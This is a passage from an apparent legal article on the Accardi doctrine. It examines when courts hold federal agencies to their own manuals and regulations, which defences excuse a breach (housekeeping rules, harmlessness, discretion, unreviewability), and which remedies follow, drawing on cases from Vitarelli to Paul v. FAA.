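The D.C. Circuit considered manuals again on February 27, 2026, in *Paul v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Federal law requires airlines to test pilots for drugs at random. A pilot who does not appear within a reasonable time, "as determined by the employer", counts as having refused. The airline must report a refusal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within two working days. A pilot who refuses may not fly for any airline until he has completed an evaluation and any required treatment and obtained a new medical certificate. The refusal makes him ineligible for that certificate for two years. It also goes into a database that airlines must check before hiring a pilot.

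Ryan Paul flew for the cargo airline Amerijet. In March 2024 he was off duty on a personal trip to Vietnam, and he said a severe sinus infection kept him from returning to Seattle by March 30 as planned. On April 2 Amerijet activated him for duty and told him to report for a random drug test in Seattle that day. Paul explained that this was impossible. Amerijet decided he had refused the test, reported him to the FAA two days later, and then fired him.

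On April 5 the FAA wrote to Paul that it was investigating "to determine whether you refused". In August it told him that it had finished investigating and would take no enforcement action, but it referred to "your refusal" and reminded him that he could not fly until he completed the return-to-duty process. When Paul's lawyer objected, the agency replied that it had made no finding about the refusal, because that decision belonged to the employer.

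The court found nothing in the statutes or regulations that settled whether the FAA had to review an airline's decision. It turned to the Drug and Alcohol Compliance and Enforcement Surveillance Handbook, an internal document that staff "must" follow unless the director of the responsible division instructs them otherwise. The handbook did not directly address the question either, but the majority found three clues in it:

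- The purpose of an investigation was to determine whether "a finding of noncompliance exists" and warrants action, which suggested two separate tasks.
- The handbook repeatedly called an airline's report an "allegation", an odd word for a conclusion that nobody may question.
- An investigation of an employee could end in "no action", which could mean that the FAA had rejected the allegation.

The majority admitted that this language was "far from unambiguous". It adopted Paul's reading because the FAA's position raised a constitutional problem. When the government gives a private body power over other people, it must generally keep final authority to approve or change that body's decisions. If the FAA was right, an airline could in effect decide who may fly under federal law, and no official would examine whether its decision was correct. The court applied the principle that judges should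 choose a plausible reading that avoids a serious constitutional doubt over one that raises it. It did not rule that leaving the airline's decision unreviewed would be unconstitutional.

After deciding what the handbook required, the court explained why it bound the FAA. The court accepted that the handbook had not gone through notice and comment and was almost certainly not a legislative rule. But it cited *Ruiz* and *Massachusetts Fair Share* and said that manuals may, in limited circumstances, bind an agency when they affect individual rights. Because the FAA conceded that it had conducted no review, the court held that the agency had arbitrarily departed from its own procedures and sent the case back for it to review Amerijet's decision. The court let the FAA choose how to conduct that review and did not decide whether Paul had refused the test.

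Senior Judge A. Raymond Randolph agreed to the remand but thought the majority had misread the handbook. He thought an instruction to determine whether a "finding" of noncompliance exists could simply mean checking whether the airline had made one, which was consistent with the FAA's position. He also saw no constitutional problem, because Paul could have appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board once the FAA's August letter accepted the airline's report and so affected Paul's medical certificate. A judge there would have heard the case without deferring to the FAA's findings, and a public body would have made the final decision.

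Randolph's reading of "finding" is at least as natural as the majority's, though he did not explain why the handbook would call a final decision an "allegation". His argument about the appeal is more important, because the majority relied on the constitutional concern twice, first to interpret an unclear passage and then to justify enforcing it. If Paul could have appealed to the Board, both steps would be much weaker. Both parties had told the court that he could not, and the majority accepted this for the August letter.

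This also limits what *Paul* means for other manuals. The opinion quotes a leading treatise's observation that cases enforcing such documents typically have "serious constitutional overtones". *Massachusetts Fair Share* had none, since the dispute was over which of two agencies could refuse a grant, but the documents in that case plainly required a joint decision. It is uncertain whether the D.C. Circuit would enforce a manual as ambiguous as the FAA's in a case that raised no constitutional question.

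### A deadline for immigration judges

The Fourth Circuit was less generous in *Alex Zalaya Orellana v. Pamela Bondi* (2025). Zalaya Orellana, a Honduran who had entered the country without authorisation in 2003, applied for cancellation of removal, a discretionary reprieve much like the one Accardi had sought. In October 2019 an immigration judge, Traci Hong, indicated that she would grant it. But the government had already reached Congress's limit of 4,000 grants a year, so she had to hold back her decision. She warned him to deal with his drinking, because another judge would be unlikely to help him if he broke the law again.

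A place became available in January 2023, after Hong had retired. A memorandum from the office of the Chief Immigration Judge provided that, within five days of learning that a place was available, the judge "will" revise the draft decision if necessary, sign it and return it. Nobody did so, and on February 24 police arrested Zalaya Orellana for felony hit and run. The government asked for a new hearing, and a second judge found that he lacked good moral character and refused the application. Zalaya Orellana argued that if the immigration court had met its deadline, he would have had his decision before the arrest.

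The Fourth Circuit held that the memorandum did not bind the immigration court. Nothing in it suggested an intent to benefit applicants or to make law. It dealt with the orderly handling of cases under the annual limit, down to the codes clerks should use to track them. The court read *Ruiz* narrowly, as enforcing a publication requirement intended to benefit people who might claim assistance. It also held that the five-day deadline would not have applied anyway, because a separate section of the memorandum covered cases in which the first judge was unavailable. That section set no deadline and required the new judge to become familiar with the record. The court also found that the delay had not prejudiced him, since the government had reserved the right to appeal and his case would still have been pending when police arrested him.

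The FAA's handbook and this memorandum both gave staff firm instructions that affected people outside the agency. The courts treated them differently because the passages served different purposes. An independent review of an accusation protects the person accused, whereas the deadline for signing a draft was, in the Fourth Circuit's view, a matter of office management. This distinction is hard to apply consistently because a deadline can both keep an office running smoothly and protect the person waiting for an answer. A court that considers only why the agency wrote a rule may overlook that protection.

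### Plans and promises of future action

Some documents describe what an agency intends to do rather than how it must treat a particular person. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let an environmental group enforce plans of this sort. The Bureau of Land Management manages about 23 million acres of federal land in Utah, including wilderness study areas that it must keep suitable for permanent protection until Congress decides their future. The group complained that the Bureau had failed to control damage from off-road vehicles, and based its case partly on the Bureau's land use plans. According to the law article *Norton v. SUWA and the Unraveling of Federal Public Land Planning*, the Bureau had promised to monitor the vehicles and close areas if warranted.

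These plans looked binding by the usual tests. The Bureau adopts them after notice and comment, and a statute requires it to manage the land "in accordance with" them. But the group wanted the Court to order the Bureau to act, not to cancel something it had already done. It relied on a provision of the APA that lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that such a claim can succeed only if the missing action is "discrete" and the law requires the agency to take it.

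The action must be discrete because courts should not supervise an agency's general performance. It must be required because a court can order an agency to do only what the law requires. Scalia gave the example of a statute that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. A court could order the Commission to issue them promptly, but could not dictate their content. A regulation with the force of law can also create a duty that courts will enforce, as in *Sierra Club v. Leavitt*, where the EPA missed a deadline.

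The Court held that the land use plans did not create such a duty. A plan is generally a statement of priorities, and the Bureau may not carry out everything in it if money runs short or something more urgent arises. But if the Bureau permitted an activity that the plan prohibited, without first amending the plan, a court could set the permission aside as contrary to law. An outsider can therefore usually stop an agency from acting against its plan, but cannot force it to do everything the plan describes.

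Whether a document binds an agency depends partly on how specific it is. A promise to monitor vehicles leaves open how often, with how many staff and at what cost, and a judge who enforced it would have to decide those things for the agency. A commitment to publish a particular report by a particular date would be easier to enforce, provided the agency had a legal duty to keep it.

### Whether enforcement discourages agencies from writing rules

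Agencies do not have to write most of their manuals, so enforcing them in court may lead agencies to write fewer. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to exclude evidence that tax investigators had obtained in breach of their agency's manual, warning that automatic exclusion might lead to "fewer and less protective regulations".

Metzger and Stack argue that managers need clear instructions to keep thousands of employees consistent, but that clearer and firmer instructions carry greater legal risk. A court may enforce an instruction against the agency, or strike it down because a document that leaves staff no discretion should have gone through notice and comment. Agencies therefore have an incentive to write vaguely. Staff must still decide cases, so they develop unwritten understandings of what the text means, and the public never sees them.

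One proposal is that courts apply the Accardi doctrine only to legislative rules. An agency that wanted to make a commitment enforceable in court could adopt a regulation, and one that wanted only to direct its staff could issue a manual without fear of lawsuits. This would preserve the advantage Magill identified, since agencies could still make their promises credible by adopting regulations.

The evidence that agencies respond in this way is thin, as Metzger and Stack acknowledge. Studies have found little sign that agencies issue guidance to avoid notice and comment, but those studies looked at policies aimed at the public, not at instructions to staff. Metzger and Stack treat the spread of disclaimers as some evidence that agencies want to issue internal rules without inviting courts to enforce them.

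*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (Nabavi-Noori, 2022) offers evidence on the other side, drawn from manuals, court papers and interviews about three agencies that handle employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration benefits. Officials at all three believed that guidance had to bind front-line staff for the agency to treat similar cases alike. Junior officials wanted firm rules too, and immigration officers wanted them partly because written instructions spared them personal responsibility for politically sensitive decisions. The agencies routinely issued binding instructions "despite the threat of judicial review".

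This suggests that agencies won't stop writing manuals, because they cannot run a large organisation without them. But it is only a partial answer, because the threat Nabavi-Noori studied was that courts would strike guidance down for skipping notice and comment, not that they would enforce it against the agency. The interviews also cannot show how much clearer the manuals would have been without any threat from the courts. Nabavi-Noori shares some of Metzger and Stack's concern and warns that adding procedural burdens would encourage secrecy.

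A better reply is that courts enforce only a small part of what agencies write. *Hansen* and the Fourth Circuit's decision leave most staff instructions outside the doctrine, and the Fifth Circuit will send back a case over HALLEX only when the breach did some harm. The proposal to exclude manuals altogether would also have stopped Massachusetts Fair Share from relying on *Accardi* to enforce a joint procedure that the two agencies had announced to every applicant. Paul would have had to ask the court to decide the constitutional question it preferred to avoid.

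Superiors can also enforce an agency's internal rules without involving judges. In a 2007 bulletin, the White House budget office stated that agency employees should not depart from significant guidance without good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Metzger and Stack compare this to an Accardi duty that the executive branch imposed on itself. But the bulletin expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a person whose case an official mishandles depends on a supervisor to notice and correct the mistake.

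## When a breach is excused

A court can find that an agency broke a binding rule and still leave its decision in place. Elizabeth Wright-Smith was a designated pilot examiner, a private individual whom the FAA authorises to test pilots. The agency ended her appointment without following its own termination procedure. In December 2024 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, still ruled against her because she had not shown prejudice, meaning that the violation had harmed her.

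Agencies can also argue that the rule existed only for their own convenience, that its wording allowed what they did, or that courts have no power to review the decision.

### Housekeeping rules

The leading case on housekeeping rules, which keep an agency's own business in order, concerned trucking. The Interstate Commerce Commission could let a company offer a new service temporarily, without a hearing, if the service was urgently needed and no existing carrier could provide it. The Commission's rules required the customer to support the application with a statement containing at least eleven items of information, including the dates and results of any attempts to get the service from existing carriers and the names of carriers that had failed or refused to provide it.

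American Farm Lines applied with the support of the Department of Defense. Vincent Caputo, the department's director for transportation policy, explained in a statement why the department needed faster service than most existing carriers offered. He left out the dates and did not give a complete list of carriers, but the Commission granted the application. Rival carriers sued, and a federal court set the grant aside because the Commission had not enforced its own rules strictly.

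The Supreme Court reversed in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). Justice William Douglas wrote that an agency may always "relax or modify its procedural rules adopted for the orderly transaction of business" when justice requires it. A court may review that choice only if the complaining party shows "substantial prejudice". The carriers could not show any, since their objections to the application filled about 156 printed pages.

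Douglas described two situations in which an agency does not have this freedom. The first is when the rule mainly gives individuals important procedural protection against an official who otherwise has unlimited discretion. His example was *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), in which the Interior Department dismissed an employee on loyalty grounds without following its own dismissal procedures. The second is when a rule requires officials to use their own judgment and they fail to do so, as Accardi had alleged.

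The outcome therefore depends on why the rule exists. In *American Farm Lines*, opponents of the grant argued that the rules protected individuals. Douglas concluded that their purpose was to give the Commission the information it needed, and quoted a Commission policy statement that said so. He thus gave considerable weight to the agency's own account of its rules. A requirement to name the carriers that refused the work also gives those carriers a specific claim to dispute.

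The D.C. Circuit looked more closely at the purpose of a rule in *Carlos Lopez v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2003). Lopez was a designated engineering representative, a private engineer who inspects and certifies aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Appointments last a year, and a statute lets the agency end one "at any time for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate". But the FAA's internal orders gave an engineer thirty days' written notice with specific reasons, a chance to respond and two levels of review. On February 15, 2000, the agency told Lopez that it would not renew his appointment when it expired on February 29. Among other things, it accused him of working on aircraft in Europe without permission.

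Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the court, held that these orders were not housekeeping rules. They did not help the FAA gather information, and the stated purpose of one was to "ensure that due process is accorded" before a final decision. They were also the only protection an engineer had. This reasoning implies that a procedural rule matters more when the statute gives the individual little protection.

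Lopez won this point but still lost his case. Douglas had treated protective rules as an exception to the general principle, which suggests that a person who relies on one need not prove substantial prejudice. Rogers still required Lopez to show that the breach had harmed him, although the same court had held in 1977 that an agency's failure to tell an employee the specific grounds for his dismissal could not be excused as harmless.

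### Harmless breaches

Section 706 of the APA requires courts to take account of the rule of prejudicial error, so a mistake that did not harm the challenger is not normally a reason to cancel the agency's decision.

Lopez received fourteen days' notice instead of thirty. The court found this harmless because he had answered the first letter, hired a lawyer, submitted material several times and used both levels of review. He did not claim that he had run short of time or would have raised another defence with more notice. He also complained that the FAA had not counselled him about his shortcomings before acting. But the official who conducted the second review had given him six months, later extended, to prove himself by submitting work for approval, and in over a year he submitted nothing.

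The D.C. Circuit still uses the test it applied to Lopez. In January 2024 it rejected a similar claim by an examiner named Orlandi, explaining that it sends a case back only if the FAA "fell substantially short" of its procedures and the shortfall prejudiced the examiner.

Courts sometimes mean different things by prejudice. In *American Farm Lines* and *Lopez*, the courts considered whether the breach had made it harder for someone to present a case. A stricter court might ask whether the agency would have reached a different decision without the breach. That is much harder to prove, especially when the decision is discretionary.

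In *Rafael Montilla v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1991), the Second Circuit refused to make an immigrant prove either. Montilla, a citizen of the Dominican Republic, had been a permanent resident of the United States since 1973. The government tried to deport him after he was convicted of conspiring to sell cocaine. At his first hearing, the immigration judge explained that he could have a lawyer at his own expense, gave him a list of lawyers who might charge little or nothing, and asked whether he wanted one. Montilla said he did not know what to do. The judge adjourned the hearing to let him think, but never asked him again.

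A regulation required the judge to make Montilla "state then and there" whether he wanted a lawyer. Montilla went through the rest of the case without one. The judge weighed his long residence, family, work record and church membership against his conviction, and declined to let him stay. The Board of Immigration Appeals thought Montilla had given up his right to a lawyer. It added that he would have had to show prejudice even if he hadn't, and that someone with such a serious conviction needed unusually strong reasons to stay.

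The Second Circuit ordered a new hearing. Judge Richard Cardamone held that Montilla had to show only that the regulation was for his benefit and that the agency had not followed it. He reasoned that sending such cases back would encourage officials to obey their rules. A prejudice test would force judges to guess how the agency would have weighed the evidence after a proper hearing, even though Congress had left that judgment to the agency. Relying on the regulation also let the court avoid deciding whether the hearing had violated the Constitution.

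Cardamone rejected the Ninth Circuit's test from *United States v. Calderon-Medina* (1979), under which breaking a rule invalidates a deportation only if the rule was meant to benefit the immigrant and the breach harmed the interest it protected. The Board had adopted this test in 1980, but said that it might presume prejudice where the Constitution required officials to follow the rule, or where they had ignored an entire set of procedures designed to ensure fair treatment.

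Three years later the Second Circuit narrowed its position in *Trevor A. Waldron v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1994). The government began deportation proceedings against Waldron, who came from Trinidad, while he was in a New York prison, and later based its case on two marijuana convictions. Nobody told him he could contact his country's consulate, and the immigration judge failed to tell him that his case would go to the Board automatically. The court first ruled in his favour, but then withdrew that opinion and upheld the deportation order.

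Judge Lawrence Pierce distinguished rights that come from the Constitution or a federal statute from rights that an agency creates. If a regulation protects a fundamental right of the first kind, such as the right to a lawyer, a breach invalidates the proceeding without proof of harm. For any other regulation, the immigrant must show that the breach prejudiced their case. Pierce feared that sending back every case with a minor breach would overwhelm the immigration system. Waldron did not claim that talking to his consulate would have helped him, and the missing notice did not matter because he had appealed to the Board anyway.

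The Third Circuit adopted the same distinction in *Leslie v. Attorney General* (2010). Neville Leslie, a permanent resident from Jamaica, was serving a fourteen-year sentence for a crack cocaine conspiracy when he appeared before an immigration judge. When the judge asked whether he was looking for a lawyer, Leslie answered, "I don't have the money, Sir." A regulation required the judge to tell him about free legal services and to check that he had received a list of them. The judge did neither and ordered his removal. Judge Ruggero Aldisert held that the regulation protected a fundamental right to a lawyer, and sent the case back without considering whether a lawyer could have helped.

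The Third Circuit later gave an immigrant named Johnson a new hearing on the same basis. The government argued that the breach had not harmed him, but the court said that under *Leslie* this did not matter. It still cited *Leslie* in the more recent removal case of a man named Robles.

Courts have a good reason not to demand proof of harm when a breach has left someone without a lawyer. The record of a hearing rarely shows which arguments a lawyer would have made, and a person without legal training may not be able to identify them afterwards. It is harder to decide which rights are fundamental. The consulate rule in *Waldron* carried out a treaty that binds the United States, yet Pierce put it in the less protected category because it did not have the same connection to due process as the right to a lawyer.

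The distinction also fits *Accardi* poorly. Aldisert pointed out that the Supreme Court had ordered relief in *Accardi*, *Service* and *Vitarelli* without discussing prejudice, and he considered his rule consistent with them. But Accardi's right to the Board's independent judgment came only from regulations, so under Aldisert's rule he might have had to prove that an independent Board would have helped him. Douglas's approach avoids this problem because he treated an official's failure to use required judgment as a separate exception.

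### Discretion written into the rule

Some rules leave officials a choice, so an agency may have no breach to excuse. *Lyng v. Payne* concerned how thoroughly the Farmers Home Administration, a lending agency within the Department of Agriculture, had to publicise emergency loans.

In April 1973, floods damaged farms in thirteen Florida counties. In January 1974, Congress temporarily restored generous terms on loans for recent disasters, including this flood. Farmers could borrow at 1 per cent interest, even if they could get credit elsewhere, and the government would forgive up to $5,000 of each loan. They had until April 2 to apply.

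The agency told its local staff to inform the news media "of the provisions of P. L. 93-237", the new law, and attached a sample press release. The release announced that farmers could apply for loans under the law but did not describe the terms. Staff sent it to local media, and newspapers in the area carried it at least twice. At most four farmers from the disaster area applied. A farmer named Payne later sued on behalf of about 2,500 others who had not known they were eligible. The lower courts found that the agency had broken its publicity rules and ordered it to reopen the programme in 1981.

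The U.S. Supreme Court reversed their decision by eight votes to one in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986). The new law did not list the generous terms but referred to an earlier statute, so a press release that mentioned the law without listing the terms was no less informative than the "provisions" it had to describe. The trial court had relied on an older regulation requiring officials to "make such public announcements as appear appropriate", but the Supreme Court held that the regulation did not justify the order either. A duty worded that way is hard to breach because it lets officials decide how much publicity is appropriate.

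Flexible wording does not excuse every breach. *Accardi* shows that a rule giving officials discretion may require them to use it, so an official who never considered publicity would have a weaker defence than one who decided a short press release was enough. A rule may also let only a particular person authorise exceptions, as the FAA handbook in *Paul* did. An agency that relies on such a clause should be able to show that that person made the decision.

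An agency's own policy can limit even a general power to waive a rule. In *Health Systems Agency of Oklahoma v. Norman* (1978), an applicant for official designation missed the federal health department's deadline by 55 minutes, and the department refused to consider its application. A federal appeals court said that refusing to waive a deadline is not usually an abuse of discretion, but it ruled against the department because this refusal contradicted the department's stated policy on waivers.

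### The government's wider argument in *Lyng*

In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1986), the U.S. Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to look beyond the wording of the press release, arguing that even a proven breach of the publicity rule would not entitle the farmers to loans.

The department based part of its argument on estoppel, which the Supreme Court had refused to apply against the Social Security Administration in *Hansen*. It said that reopening the loan programme would have the same effect as estoppel, because the government could no longer rely on a valid deadline. A person who claims estoppel must at least show that they relied on a misleading statement and were harmed as a result, and the farmers had not tried to prove that.

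The department also argued that the APA did not authorise what the farmers wanted. A court could order the agency to issue a fuller press release if it had wrongly withheld one, but the farmers were not asking for that. The department said a court could not set aside the application deadline, because the agency had adopted it properly and had not made it conditional on good publicity. It added that the deadline was itself one of the agency's regulations, so ordering the agency to ignore it would not make the agency follow its own rules.

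It also read *American Farm Lines* narrowly, as allowing an agency to relax its housekeeping rules but not allowing a court to force the agency to waive a condition for receiving public money. The loans were meant to help farmers recover from a 1973 flood, and making them years later would give the farmers a windfall. With 2,500 farmers in the class, forgiving $5,000 on each loan could have cost $12.5 million, before counting the cost of the low interest rate.

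The Supreme Court accepted only some of this. It agreed that the farmers could not have won on estoppel, and said that similar concerns might limit remedies that closely resemble estoppel. But it rejected the idea that every such remedy is automatically invalid. Because it found no breach, it did not decide whether reopening the programme would have been a proper remedy for one.

The main objection to the government's position is that it would let the agency "totally fail to provide notice" without consequence, as the appeals court warned in a passage that Justice John Paul Stevens quoted in his dissent. An order to issue a better press release would not help someone who had already missed the deadline. The government had a stronger answer on the facts of this case, because the agency had published the full terms in the Federal Register, and people are legally presumed to know what is published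 there. An agency that had hidden a programme from the people entitled to use it would be harder to defend.

### Decisions that courts do not review

The most important discretionary decision that the APA shields from review is an agency's refusal to enforce the law against someone else. *Reviewing Agency Action for Inconsistency with Prior Rules and Regulations* (Krent 1997) takes *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) as the leading case. Prisoners awaiting execution complained that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved the drugs used in lethal injections for that purpose. The agency refused to act, and the Supreme Court held that courts could not review that refusal.

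The Court presumed that an agency's decision not to enforce is unreviewable because the agency must weigh whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its priorities and whether it has enough staff and money to pursue it. The Court thought agencies were much better placed than judges to make such choices. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), it applied similar reasoning to the Indian Health Service's decision to close a clinical programme and spend the money elsewhere.

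An agency's own rule can make a refusal to enforce reviewable by giving a court a standard to apply. Krent cites decisions in which three federal appeals courts were willing to review such a refusal when the challenger claimed that it violated an agency rule. One was *Clifford v. Pena*, the dispute over foreign-built ships. Merrill also identifies this as an important practical question in the D.C. Circuit's Accardi cases.

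Krent calls the result an anomaly. Courts leave an agency alone when it has complete freedom and outside scrutiny would be most useful, but intervene when the agency has already limited itself. Krent tentatively proposes that judges in these cases check only whether the agency departed from its rule as a deliberate policy choice. If it did, Congress, the President and the public could judge the policy. This test would stop junior officials from carelessly ignoring a rule while leaving decisions about priorities to the agency. But it would weaken the principle that a rule binds until the agency changes it, because it might excuse deliberate breaches such as the Attorney General's alleged interference in Accardi's case.

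An agency's rule may let a court review only part of a decision. Lopez also claimed that the FAA had dropped him in retaliation for complaining to his congressman. The court could not consider that claim, because the statute let the agency act for any reason, but it could review whether the agency had given enough notice. In *Sheble v. Huerta* (2014), a pilot examiner said that the FAA had not explained his dismissal specifically enough. The D.C. Circuit could likewise review the adequacy of the notice but not the merits of the dismissal.

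### A notice sent three days late

Suppose a federal agency licenses commercial divers. Its regulation provides that it "shall" send a diver written reasons at least thirty days before revoking a licence. The agency sends one diver the reasons three days late, so she has twenty-seven days to respond, and then revokes her licence.

The agency would probably fail if it argued that this was a housekeeping rule, because advance notice, as in *Lopez*, gives the person concerned time to prepare a defence. The answer would be different if the agency had notified her on time and had only sent its own records office a copy three days late.

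The agency would also struggle to argue that the word "shall" gave it discretion. If the regulation allowed shorter notice when a diver was endangering other people, the agency could use that exception only if the responsible official had decided that this diver was doing so, and a delay in the mail room would not count as such a decision.

*Chaney* would not help the agency either, because it covers refusals to enforce, and revoking a licence is enforcement. Even if the statute let the agency revoke a licence for any reason, a court could still review the late notice under *Lopez*. But if the agency had refused a rival's request to revoke the diver's licence, a rule about the timing of notices would give the court no standard for judging that refusal.

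The diver's main difficulty would be showing prejudice. She might argue that the notice period protects a constitutional right, so under *Waldron* she does not have to show harm. Pierce said that a regulation may protect such a right even when it requires more than the Constitution does. But the Second and Third Circuits developed their exception for people facing deportation without a lawyer, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a notice period that was three days short. If the diver had sent a full response within the twenty-seven days, she would probably lose. She would have a much better case if a supporting medical report had arrived on the twenty-eighth day and the agency had refused to read it.

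## What a court orders when an agency has broken its rule

A person who proves a breach and overcomes the agency's defences usually wins a new decision, not the licence, job or benefit at stake. Under the APA, a trial court acts much like an appeals court, identifying the agency's mistake and sending the matter back to the agency. Courts do more when a new decision would not remedy the breach, for instance because the agency has dismissed someone unlawfully or has failed to act.

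The mildest remedy is a declaration, in which the court states that the agency acted unlawfully but orders nothing. This may be enough if officials will comply and the dispute is only about what a rule requires. It does little for someone who has already lost a job, so people usually ask for a declaration together with a stronger remedy.

In a remand without vacatur, the court orders the agency to reconsider its decision but leaves the decision in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit decides whether this is appropriate by weighing how serious the agency's mistake was against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. This milder order suits an agency that explained its decision badly but could probably explain it better.

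### Food benefits and a missing notice

The Department of Agriculture asked for that milder order in *Aragon v. Rollins* (2026), a case in the federal trial court in Washington. The department had approved pilot projects that stopped people in five states from using food benefits to buy items such as soda and candy. Its own regulation required it to publish a notice in the Federal Register at least thirty days before starting a project that would "likely have a significant impact on the public", but it published none. Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia started their projects on January 1, 2026, and Colorado followed on April 30.

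In a memorandum dated December 30, 2025, the department reasoned that no notice was necessary because the projects did not change who qualified for benefits or how much they received, and people could still buy the restricted items with cash. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this because the regulation concerned the effect on the public, not on the benefit programme. West Virginia's project alone covered all 273,981 recipients in the state, and none of them could opt out. The department had also written its memorandum four weeks after the notices for the first three states were due.

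The department argued that the omission was harmless because it had issued press releases. Jackson replied that these did not come close to giving the explanation the regulation required of how the projects would operate. The five people who sued said they would have described how the restrictions affected their health and finances, and the department's records did not show that it had considered such problems.

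On June 22, 2026, Jackson cancelled all five approvals and the memorandum and sent the matter back to the department. She refused to leave the projects running because the department had approved them under the wrong section of the statute, and a better explanation could not give it a power it lacked. She also refused to issue a permanent injunction against the restrictions, since cancelling the approvals already gave the plaintiffs what they wanted.

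The missing notice was therefore not why she chose vacatur. She found a breach in only four states, so it could not have justified cancelling the approval for the fifth, Tennessee, whose project was not due to start until July 31. Even if the notice had been the only problem, the plaintiffs would have had a good argument for vacatur, because the department could not have cured the breach by improving its reasons. It would have had to publish the notices and consider any significant comments before going ahead.

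### Winning without gaining much

Vacatur can leave the winner little better off. Kyle Millhouse, a former Marine, developed post-traumatic stress disorder while serving in Iraq. In 2008 the Marine Corps discharged him under "other than honorable" conditions for hazing and assaulting junior Marines. The Naval Discharge Review Board reconsidered his case in June 2023 under a class-action settlement and refused to upgrade the discharge. But it wrongly recorded that he already had a better, "general" discharge.

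Millhouse asked the Board to correct his papers to match. Instead, the Board reconsidered the whole case in October, recorded the discharge correctly and refused the upgrade again. A Navy regulation allowed reconsideration in only seven situations, and his was not among them. The Navy relied on the Board's manual, which allowed reconsideration after a material error.

In *Millhouse v. Phelan*, decided in August 2025 by the same Washington court, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan held that a manual cannot override a regulation adopted after notice and comment. She accepted that the Board was rationally trying to correct a mistake, but said the regulation bound it until the Navy changed the text. She set aside the October decision and sent the case back.

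The June decision, which had also refused the upgrade, remained in force. Sooknanan took no position on whether Millhouse deserved the upgrade. She also did not discuss whether the second review had harmed him, although many courts would have required him to show prejudice.

### Repeating the procedure

When an agency has broken its rules for a hearing, the court normally orders a new one. Montilla got a new hearing, and Accardi would have too if he had proved his allegation. A new hearing is harder to arrange when the agency has already deported the person.

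Jose Eliezer Martinez-Andino came to the United States from Honduras at fourteen and later received the same protection from deportation as the young immigrants in the New York litigation. Immigration officers arrested him in Montana on March 18, 2026. By the next morning he had signed forms agreeing to leave the country. He later swore that officers had told him he had no other option and had ignored or refused his repeated requests to speak to his lawyers and withdraw his agreement. The government flew him to Honduras on April 10, the day his lawyers sued.

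His lawyers relied partly on the detention standards of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which say that lawyers may visit detained clients and that ICE will notify them when a client has been transferred. In *Martinez-Andino v. Mullin* (2026), Judge Beryl Howell let the claim based on these standards go ahead because they used mandatory language and ICE had written them partly to protect detainees' right to due process.

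The government argued that the claim was moot because Martinez-Andino could now speak to his lawyers. Howell disagreed because Martinez-Andino wanted officials to repeat the removal process in compliance with the standards. She called this "exactly the sort of relief available" when an agency breaks its procedural rules. But she dismissed a separate APA claim asking the court to make the government disclose his location and let him contact a lawyer, because the government had since done both. Even after an agency has belatedly performed a duty, repeating the procedure can still undo the consequences of the delay.

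On June 23, 2026, Howell ordered the government to facilitate his return and pay for his journey. She based this temporary order on his constitutional right to due process and did not decide whether ICE had broken its standards. The ruling therefore only indirectly supports using the Accardi doctrine to bring someone back. She refused to order his release on arrival because the statute leaves that choice to immigration officials.

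### Reinstatement: *Vitarelli v. Seaton*

William Vitarelli worked for the Interior Department as an educator in Palau, a group of Pacific islands that the United States then administered. He had no job protection, so the Secretary of the Interior could have dismissed him at any time without giving a reason. Instead, the department suspended him in 1954 as a security risk. It accused him of associating sympathetically with people it believed to be communists or communist sympathisers, and of concealing the extent of those associations. After a hearing under its security regulations, it dismissed him that September on national security grounds.

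In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the Interior Department had dismissed Vitarelli unlawfully. The regulations required the charges to be as specific as security allowed, but the department's charges were vague. The hearing board was supposed to keep to relevant matters, but it questioned Vitarelli at length about his political and social beliefs and asked whether he was "a religious man". The department called no witnesses against him, so he had nobody to cross-examine.

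Justice Harlan, writing for the majority, accepted that the Secretary could have dismissed Vitarelli without any of these procedures. But the Secretary had chosen to dismiss him on security grounds, so he had to follow the department's rules for security cases.

The justices divided over the remedy. In October 1956, while Vitarelli's suit was pending, the department had produced a second dismissal notice. It was almost identical to the first and carried a 1954 date, but it left out the reasons and any mention of the security rules. The government argued that this notice had ended his employment even if the first dismissal was invalid. Five justices saw the notice as an attempt to rewrite the 1954 dismissal, not as a new decision to dismiss him, and held that he was entitled to reinstatement. Harlan added that the Secretary remained free to dismiss him lawfully in future.

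Justice Frankfurter, joined by three others, agreed that the first dismissal was invalid. He wrote that an agency must scrupulously observe a procedure it has adopted, even one more generous than the law requires. He called this a "judicially evolved" rule of administrative law. But he thought the second notice was a valid use of the Secretary's power to dismiss without reasons, so he would not have reinstated Vitarelli.

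Frankfurter's position makes some practical sense, since the Secretary could have dismissed Vitarelli again the day after he returned. But reinstatement still helped him, because a new dismissal would take effect only from its own date, and the department could not use it to label him a security risk without a proper hearing. The majority's approach also stops an agency from repairing a breach by changing the paperwork after someone has sued.

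### Orders to meet a missed deadline

Sometimes an agency breaks its rule by doing nothing, as when it misses a deadline it promised in a regulation to meet. The court then has no decision to cancel, so the person who sues asks for an order to act. Such an order intrudes more on the agency's work than cancelling a decision does, because it affects how officials use their time and money.

Agencies set such deadlines even though they often miss the ones Congress sets. Mastrodimos cites a count of more than 1,400 missed between 1995 and 2014, over half the total. One reason to set a deadline is that it can make an agency's promises more credible, as with the coal plants' waste ponds. Mastrodimos compares this to an army that lights a fire behind itself so that it cannot retreat. A deadline can also commit the next administration to a policy. New officials who dislike the policy must comply,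 go through the slow process of repealing the deadline, or miss it and risk a lawsuit.

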